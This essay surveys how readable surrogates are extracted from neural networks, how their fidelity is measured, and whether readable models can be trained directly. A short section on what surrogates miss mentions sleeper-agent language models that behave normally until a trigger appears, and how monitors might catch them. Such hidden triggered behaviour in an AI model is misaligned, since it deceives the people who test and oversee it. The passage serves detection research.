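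A legal move in Othello has to trap a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and one of the player's own. The whole rule fits in a few lines:

```
for each empty square, each of the 8 directions, and each length k of 1 or more:
    if the next k squares hold the opponent's pieces
       and the one after them holds the player's own:  the square is a legal move
```

On an 8 × 8 board, this rule covers 1,036 patterns. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found that neurons in the network often act as detectors for small groups of these patterns. The researchers scored the detectors on 60,000 board positions using F1, a measure that penalises both missed patterns and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. 610 neurons scored above 0.99. In three of the later layers, such neurons covered 75.2% of all patterns, and lowering the threshold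 to 0.9 raised the share to 90.6%.

Removing the detectors had small effects. In layers 3 to 6, it lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 15%, which suggests that those neurons suppress the move.

The network also has to work out which pieces are on the board, and its rules for this are less reliable. One of them marks three neighbouring squares as the opponent's when a piece lands on square A4 and the next two squares are occupied. This is wrong if either of those two pieces belongs to the player, but later layers usually correct the error. The best guess in the report is that the network is just a collection of independent rules, though the report doesn't rule out a concise algorithm alongside them.

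A reader's comment under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* questions whether there is a sharp distinction between an algorithm and a bag of heuristics. Someone watching a processor run a short program with loops would see only a long series of local checks. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and does many checks at once, so the same program would look like a mass of unrelated detectors. On this view, a list of rules counts as an algorithm if a short description generates the list. The 1,036 patterns meet that standard, because the program above generates all of them, but the network's coverage of them is patchy. Nobody has found a comparable description for the network's rules about which player owns each piece. Another commenter gives a reason to doubt that one exists, which is that the obvious method replays up to 60 moves in order and the network has eight layers.

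Some other game-playing networks do more than apply local rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents future best moves, and that its output depends on these representations in some positions. Leela's network treats each square of the board as a token, whereas OthelloGPT must first reconstruct the board from a list of moves, which may partly explain the difference.

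## What is lost in extraction and how it is measured

An equation, tree or program extracted from a network is much smaller than the network, so it always leaves something out. Measures of this loss often conflict, and a surrogate that scores well on one can be useless for its intended purpose.

### Agreement against return

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, measured agreement and return for the same surrogates. They trained agents on the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner with three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C. A network compressed the screen images into 16 numbers, or features. They then estimated how much each feature pushed the agent towards its choice, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. They sorted the game states into one group per action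 according to these values, picked a state on the border between each pair of groups, and trained the surrogates on the agent's choices in those states. With one example per pair of actions, each surrogate learned from only 36 examples for Ms. Pac-Man, which has 9 actions, and 153 for Road Runner, which has 18.

The surrogates were decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions. The regressions compute a weighted sum for each action and pick the action with the highest sum. In Ms. Pac-Man, the logistic regression trained to copy the PPO agent chose the same action as the agent in 82.9% of states but played noticeably worse. In Road Runner, the tree trained to copy the DQN agent chose the same action as the agent in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher.

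The follow-up, *ReShap*, which Qian and Zhao wrote with Pengfei Guo, drops the border states. It trains each surrogate on every state the agent visited and adds the lunar lander task. The measures conflict there too:

| Task and teacher | Surrogate | Agreement | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, DQN | Tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Lunar lander, DQN | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |
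| Ms. Pac-Man, A2C | Tree | 100% | 100% |

The perfect score in the last row is uninformative because the A2C agent took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. Its tree is therefore a single leaf with no tests.

On lunar lander, the DQN agent was one of the weaker teachers, so a copy could score higher by departing from it. Agreement also counts every state equally, so it can be low even when a copy performs well. In VIPER's example, a copy disagrees with its teacher at nine of ten moves and still earns almost the full reward. Some disagreements in Atari games may have no effect, because the controls include the same movement with and without the fire button.

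*ReShap* treats return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one, which is the right order for someone who wants a working lander. But a surrogate that gets twice its teacher's return clearly behaves differently from the teacher, so it is not a reliable source on how the teacher behaves.

Papers also differ in what they mean by fidelity. According to Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers commonly remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. A large fall shows that the explanation picked out important inputs, but not that anyone could predict the agent's actions from it, so such a score can't be compared with the percentages above.

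### What 99% agreement allows

A policy makes many decisions in a row, and one bad decision can end an episode. Suppose a surrogate agrees with its teacher 99% of the time, an episode contains 100 critical decisions, and the errors are independent of one another:

```
chance of no error in the episode  =  0.99^100  ≈  0.37
```

The surrogate therefore disagrees with its teacher at a critical moment in 63% of episodes. To avoid errors in 99% of episodes, it would need to agree with the teacher on 99.99% of the decisions.

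Real errors are rarely independent, which can raise or lower the chance of an episode without disagreements. If the disagreements all fall in a few unusual episodes, most episodes contain none. If they all fall among critical decisions that make up a tenth of the total, the error rate on those decisions is 10%, and the chance of an episode without disagreements drops to about 1 in 38,000. Average agreement is 99% in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. The 90% rule for programs from small transformers has the same limitation.

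### Whether people can use the trees

People accept a loss of accuracy to get something they can read, so readability needs to be tested too. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap* had 50 participants. Each participant received a tree and four states from Ms. Pac-Man, worked out which action the tree would take in each one, and rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

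This mostly tests whether people can compare numbers. The first test in the earlier tree is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, and nobody knows what feature 12 represents, since it comes from inside a network. A participant could answer every question correctly without learning whether the agent was chasing a pellet or avoiding a ghost. Qian and Zhao list the features' lack of meaning as a limitation. *ReShap* uses a language model to put decisions into words, but its explanation for one state is essentially that feature 13 was above its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs. The lunar lander trees are easier to understand because their inputs are physical quantities. The first test in one of them is whether the craft is descending faster than a certain speed.

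The *ReShap* study also seems to have used the wrong tree. Its four questions give values, mostly in the thousands, for features 2, 4 and 12, which are the features in the earlier paper's tree. The path that *ReShap* traces through its own tree tests features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds of about 20 or less. The printed trees also stop after three levels of tests, while the scores for agreement and return come from the full trees. The evidence that people can follow a tree therefore comes from different trees than the evidence that a tree plays well.

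### Copying the teacher or correcting it

Some surrogates are closer to the truth than their teachers are, as the dark matter formula was on the dense halos held out of training. Such a surrogate cannot also be a close copy. If average absolute errors measure the distances, then

```
distance(network, formula)  ≥  distance(network, truth) − distance(formula, truth)
```

On the held-out halos, the network's error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.089, so the formula's predictions must differ from the network's by at least 0.053 on average. This minimum difference grows as the formula improves on the network.

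Suppose a network estimates how much weight bridges can carry. Its estimates are right for spans up to 100 metres and too high for longer ones. Someone fits a formula to its outputs on short spans and gets the correct engineering formula, which holds at any length. An engineer designing a 150-metre bridge should use the formula instead of the network. But the formula would mislead an inspector who has to decide whether the network's past approvals of long bridges were safe, because it doesn't reproduce the network's overestimates.

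The distinction matters most when the aim is to learn what an AI system knows. A truthful surrogate can make the system appear to have knowledge it lacks, as in the bridge example. It can also leave out knowledge that the system has and people lack, because searches for short formulas favour familiar operations, and a small unfamiliar term that improves the fit only slightly looks like noise. People concerned with eliciting latent knowledge care most about where a system's picture of the world differs from ours, and a formula that agrees with our textbooks is least informative there.

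The constants in an extracted formula should be fitted to the network's outputs if the goal is to describe the network, and to real data if the goal is to describe the world. Cranmer and colleagues refitted their dark matter formula to the simulation, which suited their purpose but made the formula match the network less closely. The surrogate should also be tested on inputs that the network gets wrong, since an accurate description of the network should reproduce its mistakes. The plain sum that describes Llama's addition would fail this test, because it is correct even where Llama is wrong.

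### A proof about a tree

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* evaluates extracted decision trees by more than their average agreement with the original networks. The networks control a team of simulated drones, five in the main experiments, that search a 20 × 20 grid for three targets and send each other messages from a set of 128 symbols. Trees up to 15 tests deep have about 1,800 internal nodes per drone and agree with the networks on 97.9% of decisions. At a depth of 20, they have about 4,200 nodes and agree on 98.3%. Hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target, account for much of this agreement, since trees given only the drones' raw observations agreed on 78.2%.

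The researchers translated the trees into the language of PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a random process, and checked 18 properties. The trees met 16 of them, including all five safety properties. To find out whether the results carried over, the researchers also ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated episodes:

| Property | Required | Trees | Networks, simulated |
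|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep a safe distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Team captures all three targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

They needed the simulations because the proof says almost nothing about the networks. In an episode of 200 steps, a tree that disagrees with its network 2.1% of the time has, in the worst case, a chance to go a different way at every step:

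```
risk for the network  ≤  risk for the tree + steps × disagreement rate
                      =  0.003 + 200 × 0.021  ≈  4.2
```

A probability can't exceed 1, so a limit of 4.2 rules out nothing. For this formula to guarantee a collision risk below 1%, the trees would have to agree with the networks on 99.9965% of decisions. The simulations give good evidence about the networks, but that evidence would be just as good without the trees. The proof is more useful to someone who flies the drones with the trees instead of the networks.

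Even for the trees, the result is not a strict guarantee. PRISM can't handle the whole team at once, so the researchers analysed pairs of drones and represented the others by statistics from 1,000 simulated runs. They state that they don't claim conservative bounds. For a team of seven, they estimate that errors in these statistics could add up to 1.68 percentage points over the 21 pairs. This is more than the 1% limit on collision risk, which contradicts their statement that the risk would stay well below that limit.

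The researchers also looked at where the trees and networks disagree, which is more informative than the average disagreement rate. They found that 68% of the disagreements happened in crowded areas and only 7% when a drone was within two cells of another, which they say is why the safety results carried over. But the 7% is hard to interpret without knowing the share of all states in which drones get that close. If that share were 3%, the trees would disagree with the networks there more than twice as often as they do on average.

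### Formulas that hold only nearby

Another way to limit the loss is to describe the network only around one input. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, varies an input slightly, records how the network's output changes, and fits a linear formula to the results. SLIME, which Fong and Motani proposed in 2025, replaces the linear formula with one found by symbolic regression and adds nearby real data points. Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on eight datasets. Six were classification tasks, such as judging credit risk, and the other two involved predicting Californian house prices and the strength of concrete. They trained a small network on each dataset, chose five inputs, fitted both kinds of formula around each one, and tested the formulas on 500 new points nearby.

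On the two numerical tasks, SLIME had a higher R² than LIME at all ten inputs. LIME's R² was negative at nine of them, falling as low as −74, and SLIME's was negative at four. A negative R² means that the method did worse than a constant equal to the neighbourhood's average. The setup favoured SLIME, because Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings but fitted SLIME to the same kind of nearby points that they used for the test.

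Even a formula that matches the network perfectly at one input can disagree with it on similar inputs. For one applicant in the credit data, SLIME's formula gave almost exactly the network's probability, but it reached the same decision as the network for only 5% of similar applicants, with closer ones weighted more heavily. LIME did no better for this applicant.

The formulas can still be informative. This one describes a network's estimate of house prices around one district:

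```
price  ≈  −0.36·(rooms per house) + 1.43·(income / people per household)
```

Income divided by household size also appears in two of the other four formulas for that network, which suggests that the network relies on it fairly widely. But each formula is different, and none comes with a description of where it stops working. A full account of the network would need many such formulas and a rule for choosing between them, which could be as hard to read as the network itself.

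### Why a better explanation gives a shorter proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested explanations without relying on sampling. They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. The researchers then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each network from its weights, using as little computation as possible. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

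The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. The shorter proofs use facts found by studying the weights. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller integer, copies what it attends to, and almost ignores the order of the numbers.

Each of these regularities reduces the number of cases to check. If order doesn't matter, the proof can skip most reorderings. Because of a property of attention, the proof also only needs to check inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, if the network is right on 50 10 10 20, on 50 30 30 20 and on the other simplified versions, it must also be right on 50 10 30 20.

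| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the number | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but bounding related parts separately | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof assumes that anything the explanation doesn't cover takes the values that would harm accuracy most. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. This makes the test stricter than an agreement score, which doesn't drop when the unexplained part happens to do no harm on the sample.

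Worst-case assumptions about separate parts of a network can weaken a guarantee about the whole. Suppose one part outputs y, which can be anything from 0 to 10, and another outputs −y plus a small amount z between −0.1 and 0.1. Their sum is never below −0.1. A proof that bounds the parts separately has to assume y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, so it guarantees only that the sum is at least −10.1. Using the same y for both parts lets the proof cancel it and recover the bound of −0.1. Gross and colleagues used a rearrangement of this kind to raise the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with almost no extra computation.

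Sometimes there is no regularity to exploit. In the table of attention scores, one pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the table with that pattern changes the scores very little. But the table is the product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to allow for the small errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why random errors don't build up.

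*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any causal account of a network, however it was produced, so in principle they could also grade an extracted program. The successes so far are small. Gross and colleagues studied attention-only networks, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to the feed-forward part of a network that does clock arithmetic.

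*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) attempts the same for a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The researchers used a crosscoder, which describes the activity in all of a model's layers as combinations of one shared set of features. The error in this description can grow from layer to layer:

```
error after a layer  ≤  K × (error before it) + new error from this layer
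```

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 for every layer and each layer added an error of 0.01, the error bound after ten layers would be 10.23, about a thousand times the error added by any one layer. The researchers obtained meaningful bounds for single feed-forward layers but none for the whole model.

They also replaced the activity in each layer with the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. They scored the result on a scale where 1 means the model predicted text as well as before and 0 means it did no better than with the layer's output removed. The score fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, a decline that an average over the layers would have hidden.

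### What can hide in the remainder

A compact proof assumes the worst about the unexplained parts of a network, but it guarantees only average accuracy over inputs. With a guarantee of 95.3%, the network could be wrong on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the guarantee doesn't show which ones.

If an AI system might behave dangerously in rare situations, the inputs from those situations matter most. Researchers have trained language models, called sleeper agents, to behave normally until a trigger appears. *Interactions between crosscoder features* includes early findings that features interact strongly in such models, which might let a monitor notice something unusual without knowing the trigger.

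Average agreement can't show whether a surrogate captures rare misbehaviour. If a network misbehaves on one input in a million, a surrogate that leaves out the misbehaviour entirely can still agree with the network on 99.9999% of inputs. A tester who draws inputs at random needs about three million of them for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. A surrogate with 99.9% agreement, which would be excellent by the standards of the studies above, disagrees with the network on a thousand times as many inputs as the misbehaviour affects, and its score would be the same if the network never misbehaved.

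## Training a readable model instead

A surrogate can miss a network's rare misbehaviour only because it is a separate model. If developers trained a readable model from the start and used it, the model people read would be the one making the decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for this approach.

### The case against extraction

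Rudin argues that a surrogate that matched its teacher on every input could replace the teacher, so anyone who still needs the teacher has a surrogate that is wrong somewhere. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong on the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Rudin concludes that such a user can trust neither the explanation nor the network.

High agreement also doesn't show that a surrogate computes its answers in the same way as the original model. Some US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the scores, found that the formula depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula that includes race can reproduce scores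 computed without it.

Many people put up with these problems because they expect a readable model to be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful quantities. Her main example is a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male:               predict arrest within two years
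else if age is 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences:   predict arrest within two years
else if more than three prior offences:        predict arrest within two years
else:                                          predict no arrest
```

On the Florida data, this list has about the same error rates as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of COMPAS questionnaires contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

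The comparison with COMPAS doesn't test a short rule against a neural network, though. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would be readable if its owner published it. She also reports that standard machine learning methods are no more accurate than readable ones at predicting arrests, which is better support for readable models. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm.

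Rudin also offers a reason why accurate readable models might be common. A dataset is finite, so many different models fit it about equally well. She calls this collection the Rashomon set and argues that if it is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model. The argument doesn't help anyone find that model. CORELS looks for it by solving

```
minimise:  (share of training examples misclassified)  +  λ × (number of rules)
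```

With λ = 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it corrects at least 1% of the examples. Problems of this kind are intractable in the worst case, but CORELS solved the Florida one in under a minute.

Rudin's point about fidelity matters less to engineers who use an extracted tree or program in place of the network. For them, the tree or program is a readable model found by an indirect search, so the choice between extraction and direct training depends on which finds the better model.

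### The case for going through a network

Gradient descent can find solutions that a search over formulas or programs misses. PROPEL relies on this when it improves its driving policy as a neural network before turning it back into a program. Graph networks make the search for a formula smaller by splitting the search in two.

A network could also clean up noisy data before the search begins. Ravi Kumar and Sumitra (2026), in *Neural Symbolic Regression Using Deep Learning and Sparse Modeling*, propose training a network to approximate the data smoothly, then using sparse regression to choose a few terms from a library of functions. In the formula they give for the second step, however, the regression fits the original measurements and doesn't include the network's predictions, so the method as written doesn't use the smoothing.

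Rudin answers that a readable model might find any pattern important enough to help a network. The class of readable models has to be flexible enough to express the pattern, and someone has to solve a harder optimisation problem, often with expert knowledge of the field. She concedes that many organisations don't have people who can do this work.

### Both routes on the same task

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, compared direct training with VIPER, the method that extracts a decision tree from a trained policy. A Markov decision process is a full description of a task. It lists the states, the actions, the chance that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. Given that description, their method, OMDT, looks for the best tree of a fixed size by solving one large optimisation problem:

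```
maximise:    sum over states s and actions a of  x(s,a) × (expected reward for a in s)
subject to:  visits leaving s = starts in s + discounted arrivals in s
             x(s,a) = 0  unless the tree chooses a in s
```

Here x(s,a) measures how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. Other variables describe the tree, such as the input and threshold that each test uses. A solver adjusts the tree and the visits together, and it can prove that no better tree of that size exists if given enough time.

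Both methods produced trees at most three tests deep, so each had at most seven tests. VIPER's teacher was the best possible policy, with exact Q-values. Returns in the table are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches the teacher.

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT, after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
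| XOR puzzle | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Across all 13 tasks, direct optimisation did better on eight, tied on three and did worse on two. Vos and Verwer traced VIPER's poor result on the large frozen lake to its copying of the teacher. The player has to cross a slippery grid without falling into holes, and the perfect teacher often travels through the right-hand side. VIPER uses some of its eight leaves to copy the teacher's moves there. But the small tree never reaches that side because it can't follow the rest of the teacher's route, and it has too few leaves left to avoid the holes it does meet.

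A tree with more tests could copy the teacher better, but it would be harder to read. On a navigation task, a program needed 68 tests to copy the perfect policy exactly, but the best seven-test tree earned the same return.

These results favour direct training for small tasks with known rules. The solver needs the full list of states and probabilities, which nobody has for a racing car or an Atari game, while VIPER only needs to be able to play the game. The solver's running time can also grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Consistent with this, it did worse than VIPER on tic-tac-toe, the task with the most states.

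*Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues, 2021) compared searching for control formulas directly with fitting them to a trained policy's recorded actions. In the direct method, a network writes short formulas, a simulator tries each one, and training rewards the network for the formulas with the highest returns. The fitted formulas did worse, because a small error in an action can cause a large loss of return. For machines with several controls, the direct method does use a trained policy. It searches for a formula for one control while the trained network operates the others, then replaces those with formulas one at a time. The formulas don't have to imitate the network. Over eight standard tasks, the finished formulas ranked higher on average than seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

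Direct search is much harder with images. In *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on a simulated material with a stiff region inside a soft one. Each input is a 28 × 28 pixel image showing where the stiff region lies, and the goal is an equation for the energy stored when the material is stretched. One method jointly trains an encoder, which compresses the image to a few numbers, and a second network that can be converted into an equation.

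| Method | R² on test images |
|---|---|
| PySR on the 784 pixels | 0.434 |
| Encoder trained to reconstruct the picture, then PySR on its four numbers | 0.107 |
| Encoder trained to predict the energy, then PySR on its four numbers | 0.958 |
| Encoder and equation trained together | 0.944 |

PySR alone found a formula that uses only four pixels. It became accurate when an encoder trained on the right task chose the variables, and training everything together did about equally well. The joint method's equation is short:

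```
energy = 11.363·z2 + 2.274·z1·z2 + 1.213·z1² + 158.08
```

But z1 and z2 come from the encoder, which is an ordinary unreadable network. The correlation between z2 and the energy is 0.969, so a straight line in z2 alone would explain about 94% of the variation, almost as much as the whole equation does. The encoder has therefore nearly computed the energy before the equation is applied. Jacobson and colleagues mapped the pixels that affect each variable, which helps, but neither of the accurate methods produced a readable account of how the shape determines the energy.

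### Networks that turn into equations

The neurons in this experiment's equation network, nn-EQL, apply squares, sines, exponentials, products or other operations that the user picks, rather than all applying the same nonlinear function as in an ordinary network. Training starts with every connection present. The program then repeatedly removes the connections that contribute least and retrains the rest. At each stage, the remaining network can be written out as a formula.

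On 31 known laws of physics, the selected formulas all had an R² above 0.99, but only 19 had exactly the right form. Jacobson and colleagues say that PySR often recovers the exact form more reliably on these benchmarks. Some of the extra terms are harmless. To detect them, the researchers delete a term and measure how much the error margin needed to cover 90% of cases changes. For one law with two true terms, deleting one of them widened the margin from 0.018 to 12.0 and deleting the other widened it to 4.7, while deleting small false terms narrowed it.

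With real or unsolved problems, the right form of the equation is unknown. Jacobson and colleagues simulated 96 boundaries between copper crystals and searched for a formula that gives a boundary's energy from its angle. Separate PySR runs returned formulas with quite different terms and R² values from about 0.60 to 0.93, and the equation network returned another, with an R² of 0.79. These formulas form a Rashomon set. Having many good models helps someone who needs a sound decision rule, because a readable one is easier to find. But it also means that a readable, accurate formula may describe the wrong mechanism, which matters to someone who wants to know how crystals behave.

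On a laboratory dataset of 784 thin films of platinum and gold, the network predicted hardness from each film's X-ray pattern with an R² of 0.73 on test films and 0.87 on training films. The best single hand-chosen feature reached 0.50. The equation has eight terms and a constant, in two variables produced by an encoder. To interpret the variables, the researchers compared them with features that specialists already use. Raising one variable went with broader X-ray peaks, a sign of smaller crystals, which are known to make metals harder. Jacobson and colleagues compared their method mainly with other equation searches, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, it loses relative to an unrestricted network.

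Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026), in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, prove conditions under which training such networks directly must succeed, for laws that give a quantity's rate of change from its current value and the time. If the network's architecture can express a law that fits, training recovers such a law as the measurements become complete and noise-free. It recovers the true law only if the data also rule out every alternative. It is uncertain whether the copper data meet either condition, since they contain 96 points and no known formula covers the full range of angles.

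### Transformers that turn into programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer so that it can be converted exactly into Python. The information at each position consists of named variables, each with a fixed list of possible values. Training selects one variable as each attention head's query, one as its key and one to copy, along with a table that pairs every query value with one key value. The head then copies from the nearest position with the matching key value. The choices start as probabilities and gradually become definite during training. The finished program computes the same function as the network, so its fidelity doesn't need to be checked.

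The programs were more than 99% accurate on five of seven small tasks, including sorting and reversing a string. They were 98.4% accurate on a counting task and 75.7% accurate at listing symbols in order of frequency. The strings were at most 8 symbols long, or 16 for the two bracket-matching tasks. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, and the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, which had longer strings and more distinct symbols.

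Friedman and colleagues blame the training method more than the restrictions, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program by hand within the same restrictions, yet training didn't find it. This supports training an ordinary network first and extracting the program afterward, because the smooth search that makes networks easy to train works less well when every choice has to end up discrete.

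In one practical test, the restriction seemed to help. When the task was to label the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, the program had an F1 score of 76.1 out of 100. A standard transformer scored 70.5, and giving each word its most common label scored 66.2. The restricted and standard transformers were both small, and the sentences had at most 32 words. One easy-to-follow rule in the program favours the label "location" when the previous word belongs to a group that includes "at" and "In".

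A program that matches the network exactly can still be hard to understand. The program for sorting up to eight symbols has about 300 lines, not counting its final table of weights, and relies on many partial rules. For example, one head looks for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. Huang and colleagues decompiled ordinary transformers into much shorter sorting programs, and those transformers still worked on inputs of up to 150 symbols. The ordinary transformers seem to have learned the better method, although the two studies used different vocabularies and tests, and the decompiled programs don't match their networks exactly.

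Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, combine the two routes. Their Discrete Transformer stores single numbers instead of long vectors. Its attention heads can only fetch a number from another position, and each of its small networks takes two numbers and returns one. These pieces are simple enough for PySR to convert reliably, so extraction follows training as a planned step. For a task that asks whether the last two bits differ, the extracted code contains these lines, where x is the current bit and p the previous one:

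```
v      = 3.57·(p − 0.41)·(x − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56·v + 0.17·x + 0.17·p
```

Multiplying this out gives x + p − 2·x·p to within about 0.01, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise.

On the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the Discrete Transformer's programs were perfect on 20, compared with 21 for MIPS, which extracts programs from ordinary recurrent networks. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, that MIPS can't represent. The benchmark suits both methods, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that PySR's basic operations can't express. MIPS solved a much smaller share of its full original set. So on problems like these, designing the architecture for extraction extended the range of tasks but didn't improve accuracy.

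The design also affects which program comes out. When Zhang and colleagues removed the small networks, the model stopped computing the larger of two numbers with arithmetic and instead pointed attention at the larger one. In a spring simulation, hiding the two most recent outputs led the model to a different formula, mathematically equivalent to the usual one. A scientist could use such restrictions to look for a preferred form, but the program's form then reflects the restrictions as well as the data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they trade expressive power for readability. A task that needs information from many positions may require more layers as the input gets longer.

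### Transformers with most connections removed

Those designs have only handled small tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied a looser restriction to language models that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer over time until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining network was, on average, about 16 times smaller than the one left after pruning an ordinary model that predicts code equally well.

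In one model, the part that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

Reading a different part of a model let the researchers predict one of its errors. The model decides whether a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over everything it has read. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This correct prediction is stronger evidence than agreement on a random sample, because it was specific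 and came from reading the mechanism.

Such clear cases are not yet typical. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function that identifies those places. A weight passed if the function kept working on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models passed, compared with 9.6% in another group's sparse model and 1.5% in that model's ordinary counterpart. Most nonzero weights in even the sparse models still have no short description. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

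Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Some of this comes from fixable inefficiencies, such as neurons that stop responding during training, but a more basic cause is that current hardware handles scattered nonzero weights badly. The researchers don't expect models of this kind ever to reach the frontier. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both ability and readability, but they could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the heavy computation and the loss of readability at scale both remain problems.

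### World models written as code

A language model can also write a readable model directly. In *WorldCoder* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), an agent explores a simple environment, such as a grid of rooms and boxes, while a language model writes a Python program that predicts the next state and the reward. When a prediction is wrong, the language model revises the program. The program must also be optimistic, meaning that a planner can find some route to a reward in it, so that the agent has something to try before it has earned a reward. WorldCoder needed far less experience than deep reinforcement learning. It also used less computation than agents that consult a language model at every step, because the planner can reuse the finished program. Moving to a related environment only required editing the code.

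WorldCoder assumes that an action always has the same result and that the state arrives as a neat description. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the first assumption. It combines many small programs, each predicting one aspect of what happens next, and adjusts the weight of each. From a few observations, it built models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge that a planner could use, including on unseen levels. Like VIPER's Pong tree, it still needs something else to identify the objects on the screen, which it receives as a list.

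These systems don't train a network on the environment, so their code doesn't have to match a network's behavior, and observations can refute any line of it. But they rely on an unreadable language model to propose the rules. The model can easily propose a rule about keys and doors, which appear often in its training text, but it may not be able to write down a regularity that people have never described. A network trained on data might learn such a regularity, so extraction may have an advantage for new science. The dark matter formula is the closest example, though its form was similar to what cosmologists already used.

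### Can readable systems keep pace?

Extraction only works if the teacher contains a compact rule, as the graph networks did and the transformer trained on orbits may not have. Direct training only works if the readable class includes an accurate model. It does for records of prior offences, but it did not for raw pixels in the materials experiment. When direct training fails for this reason, poor accuracy usually reveals it, whereas the cause of a failed extraction is less clear. A trained network also helps with direct training, because its accuracy shows how much predictable structure the data contains. Rudin accepts this use of networks, and she proposes requiring organisations that sell black boxes to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

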